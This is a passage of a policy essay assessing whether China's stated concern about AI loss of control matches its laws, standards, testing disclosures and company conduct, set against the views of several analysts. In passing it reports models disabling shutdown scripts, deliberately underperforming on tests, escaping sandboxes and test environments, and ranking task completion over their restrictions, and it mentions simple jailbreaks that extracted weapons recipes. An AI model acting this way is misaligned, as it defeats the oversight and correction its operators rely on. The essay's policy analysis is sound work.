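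Long-running talks allow this kind of follow-up. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode, features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security. The topics include both sides' concerns about cyberattacks and biological risks that AI makes worse. Chen's essay covers cyberattacks at length, but none of its six risks is biological. Perhaps the Chinese experts in the dialogue worry about biology more than the ministry does, or perhaps they raise it because they have learned that Americans like to discuss it. A participant who has known them for seven years could judge that far better than a reader.

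People do not necessarily speak freely in these closed-door meetings. Chinese participants may have colleagues in the room and may have to report back. American participants also want information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes former US officials who say that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Chinese officials can read, and an expert who suspects that the Americans are looking for vulnerabilities will withhold the most interesting ones.

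Outsiders also have to take the results on trust, because participants usually agree not to attribute remarks. When one of them reports that the Chinese side is "genuinely worried", readers can't check who said what. That participant has often spent years on the dialogue and would like it to have been worthwhile. Such reports are still useful, but specific ones deserve more weight than general expressions of optimism. "Two people from different institutes separately told me they would stop training at this threshold" is useful to an analyst, and would be more so if either person later published it in Chinese.

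## Comparing what is written with what is done

In his July 2026 speech, as quoted by MIRI, Xi Jinping called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Three years earlier Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These are concrete measures, so readers can check whether China has them.

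An analyst can list what a state or an institute would do if it meant its warnings, then look for each item in law, funding, staffing, research and company conduct. Lists drawn up abroad tend to measure whether China has copied American ideas, and starting from Xi's own list reduces that problem. But an action is evidence of worry only if an unworried state would be less likely to take it (Spence's condition for a costly signal), and some actions meet this condition much better than others.

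| Action | Who might do it without being worried |
|---|---|
| Publish guidance that names loss of control | A state that wants to look responsible abroad |
| Pay for safety research | A state that wants reliable products and respected scientists |
| Make companies test models before launch | A state that fears forbidden content |
| Bind companies to act when a model reaches a dangerous capability | Hardly anyone, because the rule slows companies the state wants to succeed |
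| Delay a release on safety grounds | A state that wants to keep a strong model to itself |

### Three versions of one framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to The Straits Times, the first edition explicitly left open the possibility that a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the 2025 edition kept the structure but refined the list of risks and added principles for grading them. The 2025 edition also described a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the step before an AI seeks power. It adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected to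 human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes risks that have already appeared. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that noticed a test and deliberately did badly on it, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds like the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, though the framework names no company. It adds that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (AI systems making better AI systems), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control.

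Some of the document's complaints could have come from a diplomat. The drafters object that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off the AI supply chain, and that outsiders can't audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, the kind that the leading American companies sell. But they also concede that people can remove or weaken the safeguards on an open-source model, and that nobody can then repair every copy. This concession is awkward for Chinese industry, because China's best-known developers release their models openly. It is therefore better evidence of the drafters' technical judgement than the complaints are.

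The document also has a diplomatic use. It includes an English version after the Chinese one. The day after its release, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited it when foreign reporters asked about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A state that only wanted to look responsible could have published the same document.

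### What Chinese law makes companies do

The framework is guidance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst and founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that it calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legally enforceable right to ongoing monitoring of that training. Its opening principles describe innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务). For catastrophic risks, they include a promise to study guidelines that everyone can agree on.

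The binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A company may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and afterwards it must police content, protect users and label AI-generated output. The Measures also cover how companies handle and annotate training data, and let regulators inspect the data and algorithms.

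These rules burdened companies. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a podcast transcript, Sheehan recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the Measures and worked through the first approvals, which were essentially licences. Approval has since become more like registration, but companies still have to run many tests and submit the results. Sheehan says they spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political content and social issues, which fits the 2025 standards and their question banks.

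Beijing feared that AI would give the public forbidden answers, so it made its own companies wait, even though they were trying to catch up with ChatGPT that year. It hasn't yet imposed a comparable delay over loss of control. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found that the new framework creates no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

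The Measures are also poorly suited to this danger because they apply to companies that serve the public, while the incidents that the TC260 drafters describe happened during testing. A laboratory that ran a powerful model only on its own computers would not be offering a public service. Zhao points out that even publishing a model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run it) may not clearly count as one.

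Since 2023 the binding rules have mostly dealt with other harms. China has finalized a regulation on emotional "AI companions" that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. For AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the same issue describes only a 90-page report by a major standards body, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards. The revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, one of the items on Xi's list, mention frontier risks only briefly.

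The rules on agents are changing fastest. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, which is close to the stop button that Zhang Jun asked for. Because this requirement sets no minimum, it is hard to say when a company has broken it. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world.

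That draft is the most useful thing to watch. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the second version of the framework as a roadmap for standards, and a mandatory agent standard would be the first big step on it. The written warnings will have led to a sacrifice if the final text requires a company to stop an agent that gets around its controls and a regulator then enforces that rule against a well-known firm. They will not have done so if the standard mostly covers what agents may say.

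### Who can make anyone comply

According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC hasn't rushed to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and that it uses the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence.

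Scientists who worry about frontier risk have a place in this system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covers a new TC260 working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with police and security bodies as vice-chairs. Chairing this group is a better position than a seat on CnAISDA, because TC260 standards can become compulsory and CnAISDA can't bind any developer. But Zhou shares the group with officials who understand *anquan* mainly in terms of subversion and crime, and the CAC still guides TC260.

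Outside such committees, scholars have less power. According to Geopolitechs, many of the academic debates on AI governance have limited influence on policy. Three separate groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws, but in August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, which suggests a general law was still some way off. A phrase about human control from Xue Lan's committee did appear in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but experts seem able to supply the leadership with wording more easily than with binding rules.

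The Ministry of State Security is powerful, but the six risks its minister published did not include loss of control. The planning agency and the industry ministry, which both signed the May policy on agents, are mainly responsible for growth. In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which CAICT summarises as aiming to spread AI through the whole of society and integrate it deeply there. TC260's documents rank lower, because it belongs to the national standards administration, several levels below the State Council. A provincial official choosing between installing AI in hospitals this year and waiting for better tests will presumably notice that the policy of spreading AI comes from the higher body.

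ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* says that independent safety work in China "has basically no money". Forbes counts 539 billionaires in the country, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the party's leadership, so private donors have not built a network of independent institutes like those in San Francisco or London. A graduate in Beijing who worries about AI can take an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of safety jobs, and is otherwise expected to find a "real" job. The article attributes this shortage more to material conditions than to ideology. I think this explanation is mostly right for the graduates, but less so for the state, which wrote the charity rules and could pay for the jobs itself.

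### Research papers and test results

The most encouraging evidence is the growth in published research. Concordia AI's 2026 annual report found that Chinese groups published roughly 60 per cent more papers on frontier AI safety per month in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. This growth came before Xi's July speech, so the researchers weren't echoing it. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 such papers a month in the half-year before May 2024, and named 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them.

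A 60 per cent rise in safety papers is hard to judge without the number of papers. AI research of every kind has been growing quickly, and if the total also rose by 60 per cent, safety's share didn't change. Publishing papers is also easier than accepting delays, because a professor can publish on deceptive models without slowing any company down.

The figures for companies are worse. Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6 per cent). Nine of those results were available at or before launch.

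The two counts are compatible. A developer passes Concordia's test with one published result in a year, while SemiAnalysis counts every release, including those from years when few companies anywhere published such tests. Many of the 857 were probably small models or variants that nobody would test for dangerous capabilities, so the 3.6 per cent figure makes the companies look a little worse than they are. But SemiAnalysis also raised the figure by accepting ordinary tests of toxicity or privacy as disclosures. Its most damaging finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

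Outsiders have filled some of the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT again invited companies to register for its safety assessments in 2026. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, published its own assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model was much safer than its predecessors but sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun's chief executive was careful to add that the problem wasn't specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun needed no permission to run the test because DeepSeek's weights are public, and in this respect Chinese models are easier to check than American ones.

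### Has anyone held back a model?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory recommends suspending any model that reaches its red zone, which is the clearest rule in Chinese writing about when to stop. No model it tested had reached that zone, so nobody has had to follow the rule. The 2026 edition of the laboratory's risk framework adds methods for reducing several of the risks.

There seems to be no documented case of this framework delaying a release. The laboratory has no legal power over Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it judges the models it develops itself. The framework would become much stronger evidence if the laboratory delayed one of its own models and named the threshold responsible, or if TC260's working group, which the laboratory's director chairs, wrote the red lines into a standard.

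Companies have taken a few steps that look like restraint. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 report a staged release of GLM-5.3 by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi models for cyber offence. The staged release comes closest to a sacrifice, since holding back part of a model gives rivals time. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

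The models' behavior is less reassuring. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which an earlier Kimi refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The think tank that had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China.

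Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites results like these to suggest that the government's rhetoric on AI safety is insincere. Its testers got recipes for weapons and drugs from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models with a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before, and it asks how a country so fixated on regulating AI can lag on something so basic. The tests are good evidence that the rules don't address this danger. They are weaker evidence of insincerity, because a worried regulator can still write bad rules, and open models are harder to protect whoever makes them. The simplest explanation is that companies made their models safe against the things regulators tested for.

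### Why a believer might not act

Law can lag behind belief by years. The TC260 drafters first named loss of control in September 2024, and two years later no binding rule dealt with it directly. Beijing regulated generative AI less than a year after ChatGPT came out. But chatbots were already giving forbidden answers in 2023, while agents that break out of tests became a public problem only in 2026. Measured from then, a policy in May and a mandatory standard in preparation by September are fairly quick.

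States can also act without the public seeing it. DeepSeek reportedly ran frontier tests that it never published, and other companies may have done the same. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said that future findings would go through state databases. Beijing may therefore know much more than foreigners do about its companies' near misses. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy, says she thinks a major incident could make Beijing tighten its control of open models. She also thinks its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would become secretive and not share what had happened.

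A government can take a step that improves safety for other reasons. In October 2026, Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI to its readers. If Beijing someday stops a company from publishing a powerful model, it could be because it fears misuse abroad or because it wants to keep the technology at home, and the announcement would probably mention safety either way. The timing and details would help show which motive was behind the decision. For example, a rule meant for safety should also restrict dangerous use inside China.

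Competition is the most serious difficulty in inferring beliefs from actions, because leaders who believe AI is dangerous may act like those who doubt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent if everybody races, 9 per cent if only China slows down, and 4 per cent if China and the United States both do. Leaders who sincerely believed this could still refuse to slow down alone, because American laboratories would carry on and China would lose ground in a technology it considers vital. They would have a particular reason to distrust Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier, which, as Zhao notes, comes with measures to keep chips from China and preserve the American lead.

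Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and Zhao observes that a company has reason to release products faster when its funding depends on showing growth. Open models have also become a national asset. According to Trivium China, about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

Competition explains why a worried government would not slow its companies down alone, but not why it would leave dangerous capabilities untested. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs little compared with training it, and reduces the danger whatever Washington does. The same is true of containing agents and reporting incidents. These precautions are therefore the best test of whether the government's concern is sincere, and China's record on them is mixed. It requires incident reporting and is working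 on containing agents, but it does not require companies to test for dangerous capabilities.

### The same test in Washington

Whether that record is poor depends on what other governments do, and the United States would not meet every item on the list either. Colville notes that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees that the public learns of AI incidents. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes them as relying on the companies' own evaluations and safety frameworks. Beijing has not adopted the idea of having outside evaluators work inside laboratories, and it is still a proposal in the United States too.

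American leaders' statements about AI are also less cautious than Xi's. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that he called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". Neither government agreed to slow anything down.

But Trump's administration had already taken Anthropic's Claude Fable offline, according to ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, and Beijing has done nothing similar over frontier risk. Schneider quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the new American arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". An analyst who compared only official statements would conclude that China's government was more worried than the American one, while an analyst who compared only interventions against frontier models in 2026 would conclude the opposite.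 Neither would learn much about what the leaders privately believe.

American companies publish more than Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed embarrassing incidents with little legal pressure to do so, and they and Google DeepMind have issued safety reports for some major models. They also keep building the systems that their executives warn about. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American releases, so its 3.6 per cent does not measure the gap between the two countries.

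## Where China watchers disagree

Two analysts of Chinese AI policy read Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay very differently. Lee, who directs global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, called it the clearest evidence that the party-state worries first about its own control. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer listed it among signs that China was discussing large dangers, and said that Chen had touched on existential ones. Lee's reading is closer to the text, because loss of control over AI isn't among Chen's six risks. But one minister's essay can't settle the wider dispute, in which English-speaking China watchers take three main positions.

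Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think Chinese concern about frontier risk is real and growing, as does the institute MIRI. Lee, Alex Colville of the China Media Project and the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang think political control comes first. Schaefer thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the American account of them.

### "Real and growing"

Sheehan made the fullest case for growing concern in 2024. It has three premises:

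1. Senior Chinese scientists warn, at home as well as abroad, that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Officials consult these scientists and have put some of their wording into party documents and standards.
3. Official attention to frontier risk keeps rising.

If all three hold, leading experts are genuinely worried and their worry is gaining ground with officials.

The scientists' warnings are explicit. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with foreign colleagues that raised the possibility of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A critic can object that foreigners mostly hear from people in China who are worried about AI. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes a growing group of Chinese journalists, policy experts and academics whose complaints include hype, poorly coordinated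 deployment and lost jobs. People who expect AI to disappoint have little reason to fear losing control of it. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, adds that neither China's leaders nor the founders of its AI companies call superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity, as Sam Altman did in 2015.

Sheehan's premise doesn't require a majority, though. It holds if the scientists whom officials consult are worried, and Yao and Xue are among those scientists. Some founders may also be changing their views. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, wrote in Foreign Policy in 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Zhipu had both recently spoken about human-level AI and stressed safety evaluation. She thinks a consensus on safety like the American one is forming in China. She was writing for Americans just before a summit, so she had good reason to stress agreement,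 but readers can look up what the two executives said.

Colville mainly objects to the second premise. He accepts that the words match but denies that they mean the same thing. He thinks the 2024 company pledge uses *anquan* much as the 2025 standards do, with political security at the top. Singer had cited that pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers. The pledge is too vague to support that claim, but Colville has more trouble explaining the Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight, which isn't about chatbot content. After the plenum, his own organisation, the China Media Project, published an interview in which a specialist counted the clause among the strongest signs yet that AI safety was "getting a hearing" at the top. The latest edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework is even clearer evidence against his reading, because it covers models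 that disable their shutdown scripts, which is an engineering failure whatever one thinks of the party.

Rising official attention could also be partly due to foreign pressure. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first resisted American requests to discuss AI safety. He thinks it changed its mind when it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that agreeing had little downside. But foreign pressure explains the talks better than it explains the standards work of TC260's AI safety working group or *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival, neither of which came from American diplomats.

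Sheehan hedges more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He wrote in 2024 that China had many other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which required nothing new of anyone, and that its leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. In the ChinaTalk conversation, recorded in May 2026, he said that people involved in the framework's 2025 edition had told him that safety was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Contacts who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy gave him conflicting accounts of how officials had reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model. Some officials seemed to see it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that CnAISDA, the body foreigners most often cite as proof that China is serious, has limited resources.

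MIRI makes a stronger claim with less support. Its July 2026 memo presents a list of Chinese statements as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", but does not assess how far they can be trusted. Most come from international meetings or from texts addressed to foreigners. At Davos in January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and said that China was ready to discuss rules under the United Nations. The offer is real, but it is for talks in the forum where China has the most support. The memo is more useful as a list of positions that American negotiators could ask Beijing to honour.

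### Political control comes first

Colville wrote his 2025 critique for the China Media Project because he thought Western researchers and developers were starting to believe that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

His first premise is that the rules binding companies, above all the 2025 standards, rank political security highest. The results can look odd abroad. Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, yet Colville got a reply from its model saying that Taiwan has no "democratization process".

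Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Beijing tends to control a new technology, then harness it, then govern its side effects. With the internet, it cracked down on influential bloggers between about 2012 and 2014, making people legally liable for a false post that others shared 500 times. It then campaigned to spread the internet through the economy, and laws on personal data and monopolies came later. In his account, the control phase for AI ran from 2021 to 2023, the "AI+" campaign is the harnessing phase, and governing has only begun. If he is right, content rules dominate because it is still early. But the analogy doesn't prove that the next rules will deal with frontier risk, and internet censorship remained in place after the laws on side effects came.

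Sheehan and Singer were also less naive about control than the critique implies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), published shortly before the critique, named control and growth as the two imperatives that had shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017. The disagreement is over whether a third concern is joining them.

Colville also argues that the party's idea of safe AI is itself dangerous. He cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts among catastrophic risks an AI that helps authoritarian regimes "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". By that standard, a chatbot that gets full marks on China's tests would be contributing to a catastrophe. Anyone who shares Hilton's values should accept this argument. It doesn't show that Chinese officials are indifferent to an AI escaping human control, and Colville doesn't say that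 it does. He thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but he objects to the word "consensus".

Lee maps who has power. She argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while China's main debate is between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC are responsible for control, and the planning agency and the industry ministry for speed, which mostly means how fast the country adopts AI. The AI+ initiative aims for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The people who worry about frontier risk, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in universities and around the science ministry, have much less authority. Lee also finds little sign in the military's public doctrine that it wants restraint.

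Lee admits that the two camps overlap. The industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework. Concerns about frontier risk could therefore lead to binding rules through the control bureaucracy. But AI+ has percentage targets and deadlines that officials can be held accountable for missing, while the framework's section on losing control of AI has neither.

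Wang supplies the last premise, that nobody in China can push back. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. She attributes the lack of public opposition to "control, not consent". American AI policy comes out of disputes among courts, companies, journalists, unions and parents. China's government has dismantled the organisations that could turn private worry into pressure, and has taught company founders to leave the big questions to the state. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. Executives of the AI company Manus could not leave China while the government investigated its sale to Meta.

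The best evidence against Wang comes from cases where ordinary people influenced the state. Samm Sacks (2026), a fellow at the American think tank New America, gives examples in a Financial Times column that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. When Baidu deployed a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers protested and the leadership noticed. Courts across the country have sided with people who sued over jobs lost to AI. Wang's reply, in effect, is that the party does respond to social concerns, but from the top down and on its own terms, which is different from letting society pressure it. Her distinction is sound, because taxi drivers who could embarrass a city government still could not found a union to oppose driverless cars.

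A party obsessed with control has its own reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, so it is a mistake to infer from "control comes first" that "frontier risk comes last". Gewirtz said he could think of no regime more given to planning for catastrophes and worst cases than the party under Xi. Without independent critics, outsiders can't check what officials think, and a mistaken official view will survive longer, but the lack of critics doesn't show what that view is.

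### Yes to the risk, no to the American version

Schaefer argues, according to the summary of her October 2026 Trivium episode, that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept "the premise that its own progress is the problem". This is her explanation for why China's foreign ministry and state media were so rude about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development, even though Beijing worries too.

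She argues that Beijing's dismissive tone is a poor guide to its policy, because it already regulates AI heavily and plans to do more. Lee would object that most of these rules deal with other harms, but that is less true than it was. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that officials have drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code, though testing whether models would help with weapons remains voluntary.

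She also has to show that Beijing objected to the terms that came with the warning, not to the warning about AI's dangers, and the timing supports her. Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said in June and July that safety might require going slower. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements and the government didn't react. Amodei's essay of 12 September made the same argument, but it also called for tighter chip controls on China and described the party as the chief authoritarian threat. The foreign ministry attacked it within two days. Sheehan and Zhuang say the party will always respond first to an attack on itself.

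The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei's essay was also more detailed and much more widely discussed than the summer statements, and came just before a summit. But state media coverage also fits Schaefer's account. The Global Times editorial that CNA quotes warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The editorial used this danger as an argument for including China, so it could hardly call the danger imaginary. The same newspaper went further three days later, when *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

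An accusation that covers both sides of a debate is a warning sign. If slowing down and racing ahead both count as containment, no American proposal could count as sincere, and "we reject your version" becomes a way to reject every version. Beijing also has material reasons to object. Chinese companies lead in open models, and according to Schaefer, Beijing now calls a ban on distillation (training one model on another's output) an unfair trading practice. With those interests, it would find fault with the American account of AI risk whether or not it believed in the risk.

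Some of the distrust is unofficial. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose greatest worry about AI is that an American company will own it. He says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He also admits that AI will soon do his job as well as he can, and that he has no choice but to join the arms race.

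Chan explains the same behaviour differently. Chinese companies think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, and policymakers seem to agree. On this account, Beijing turned down a slowdown because it saw no emergency. Schaefer's and Chan's explanations could both be true, but they predict different responses if Chinese laboratories caught up and their models began to improve themselves. Chan's implies that officials would become more interested in slowing down, while Schaefer's implies that they would keep resisting anything that treated Chinese progress as the danger.

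### Which sincerity is in dispute

Much of this disagreement arises because the analysts are answering different questions. Sheehan's evidence is mostly about what experts believe and what official bodies have put in writing, while Colville's and Lee's is mostly about what the state enforces. Huang Tiejun of BAAI can be sincerely worried about AI risk while the CAC focuses on chatbots' answers about Taiwan. Schaefer is describing a bargaining position, which a state can hold whether or not it believes in it.

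China watchers still disagree about whether the state would give something up to reduce a frontier risk. A biological case would test this better than a runaway AI agent, which Lee would expect a party bent on control to stop anyway. Suppose a Chinese model correctly refused every political question but could help a foreign group make a virus. If regulators delayed its release, Colville and Lee would have to revise their view, because control over Chinese society would give regulators little reason to delay it. If regulators knew about the danger and allowed the release, Sheehan would have to accept that the concern he has documented doesn't extend beyond the experts. The mandatory standard on agents will give earlier but weaker evidence.

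Schaefer's thesis would be weaker if Beijing dismissed a proposal that left out chips and asked American companies to slow down first. It would also be weaker if Beijing restricted its own open models without a major incident, which she expects would be necessary.

### How much Chinese-only texts count

The optimists and the pessimists both prefer texts written for Chinese readers, but they rely on different ones. Sheehan relies on conversations, research papers, party documents and speeches, in which professors choose what to say. Colville relies on technical standards, which companies have to comply with, and on the standards' sample questions. Only MIRI relies heavily on statements made abroad.

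Chinese-language discussion among people with no diplomatic duties offers some evidence here. Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of China's technology press covered the slowdown proposals factually, and that the sceptics questioned either Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work. This gives Schaefer some support, because a commentator who thought the danger was nonsense would presumably say so before questioning motives. It also fits the AI Frontiers finding that Chinese technology media relay Western essays on AI risk in earnest.

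Sheehan and Zhuang report that some influential members of China's AI policy community have told them in private that they are increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. This is their most interesting claim, but readers can't check it. The people they spoke to were talking to foreigners and had reasons to be agreeable. The same views published under a name in a Chinese policy journal would be much stronger evidence.

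Texts written for officials would give everyone reason to revise their views. If the courses that train party cadres taught loss of control as a problem officials must prepare for, Lee would have to credit the frontier-risk community with more influence than she does. If the courses covered only deepfakes, leaks of state secrets and unemployment, Sheehan would have to explain why the experts' warnings had reached *Qiushi* but not the classroom. Schaefer's view depends on whether Chinese officials reject the American account when they write for each other or only when foreigners are listening.

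### Whether unenforced guidance is evidence

TC260's framework is not binding, but Sheehan values it as a preview of the rules that regulators may make. Sacks reads a September report on frontier AI risk, connected to the CAC, in a similar way. She says that a reader could at first mistake it for an American or European memo, because it covers risks from attacks on power systems and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for evaluation before deployment. Colville would answer that companies obey the standards and can ignore the other documents.

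Companies have responded differently to the new regulation on companion chatbots and to the framework. In the summer of 2026, Sacks met many firms in China that were anxious about the regulation, and some had pulled their AI agents from app stores to be safe. Nobody has reported a company taking similar precautions because of the framework.

A researcher could test the value of guidance fairly easily by listing each measure in the framework's 2024 edition, from content filters to safeguards against self-copying, and counting how many had become binding three years later. If measures against loss of control had become law about as often as measures on content, guidance would be a good predictor of law and Colville should give it more weight. If only the content measures had become law, Sheehan should read the framework's boldest passages as a statement of what the drafters would like. Schaefer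 would expect a binding rule on loss of control to work very differently from American proposals, for example by using state inspectors instead of independent evaluators.

Some early results favour Sheehan. He wrote in 2024 that the signs to watch were whether China gave more power to institutions concerned with frontier safety and whether regulators built their tests into the rules. TC260's working group under Zhou Bowen, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China, partly meets the first condition. Regulators have not yet built the tests into the rules.

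### Whether silence means indifference

Wang and Lee give different explanations for the same silence. Wang thinks people don't object because they can't. Lee, writing about companies, thinks they have more pressing worries, since a politically awkward answer can put them out of business long before a catastrophe does. The shortage of paid safety jobs probably keeps some people quiet too. Chan thinks many don't believe the danger is near.

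In May, Sheehan and Gewirtz disagreed about why Chinese experts talk much less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans feel besieged by foreign terrorists while the party mainly fears the United States and domestic enemies. Gewirtz called it a bad take. He argued that the party feels besieged by everyone, so its calm must come from assumptions about what AI can do, and that those assumptions may be changing. Jordan Schneider, the host, pointed out that people in China can't freely discuss terrorism in public. The disagreement matters for policy because showing Chinese officials a convincing test result could change their minds if Gewirtz is right, but might not if Sheehan is, since they would still expect any attack to happen elsewhere.

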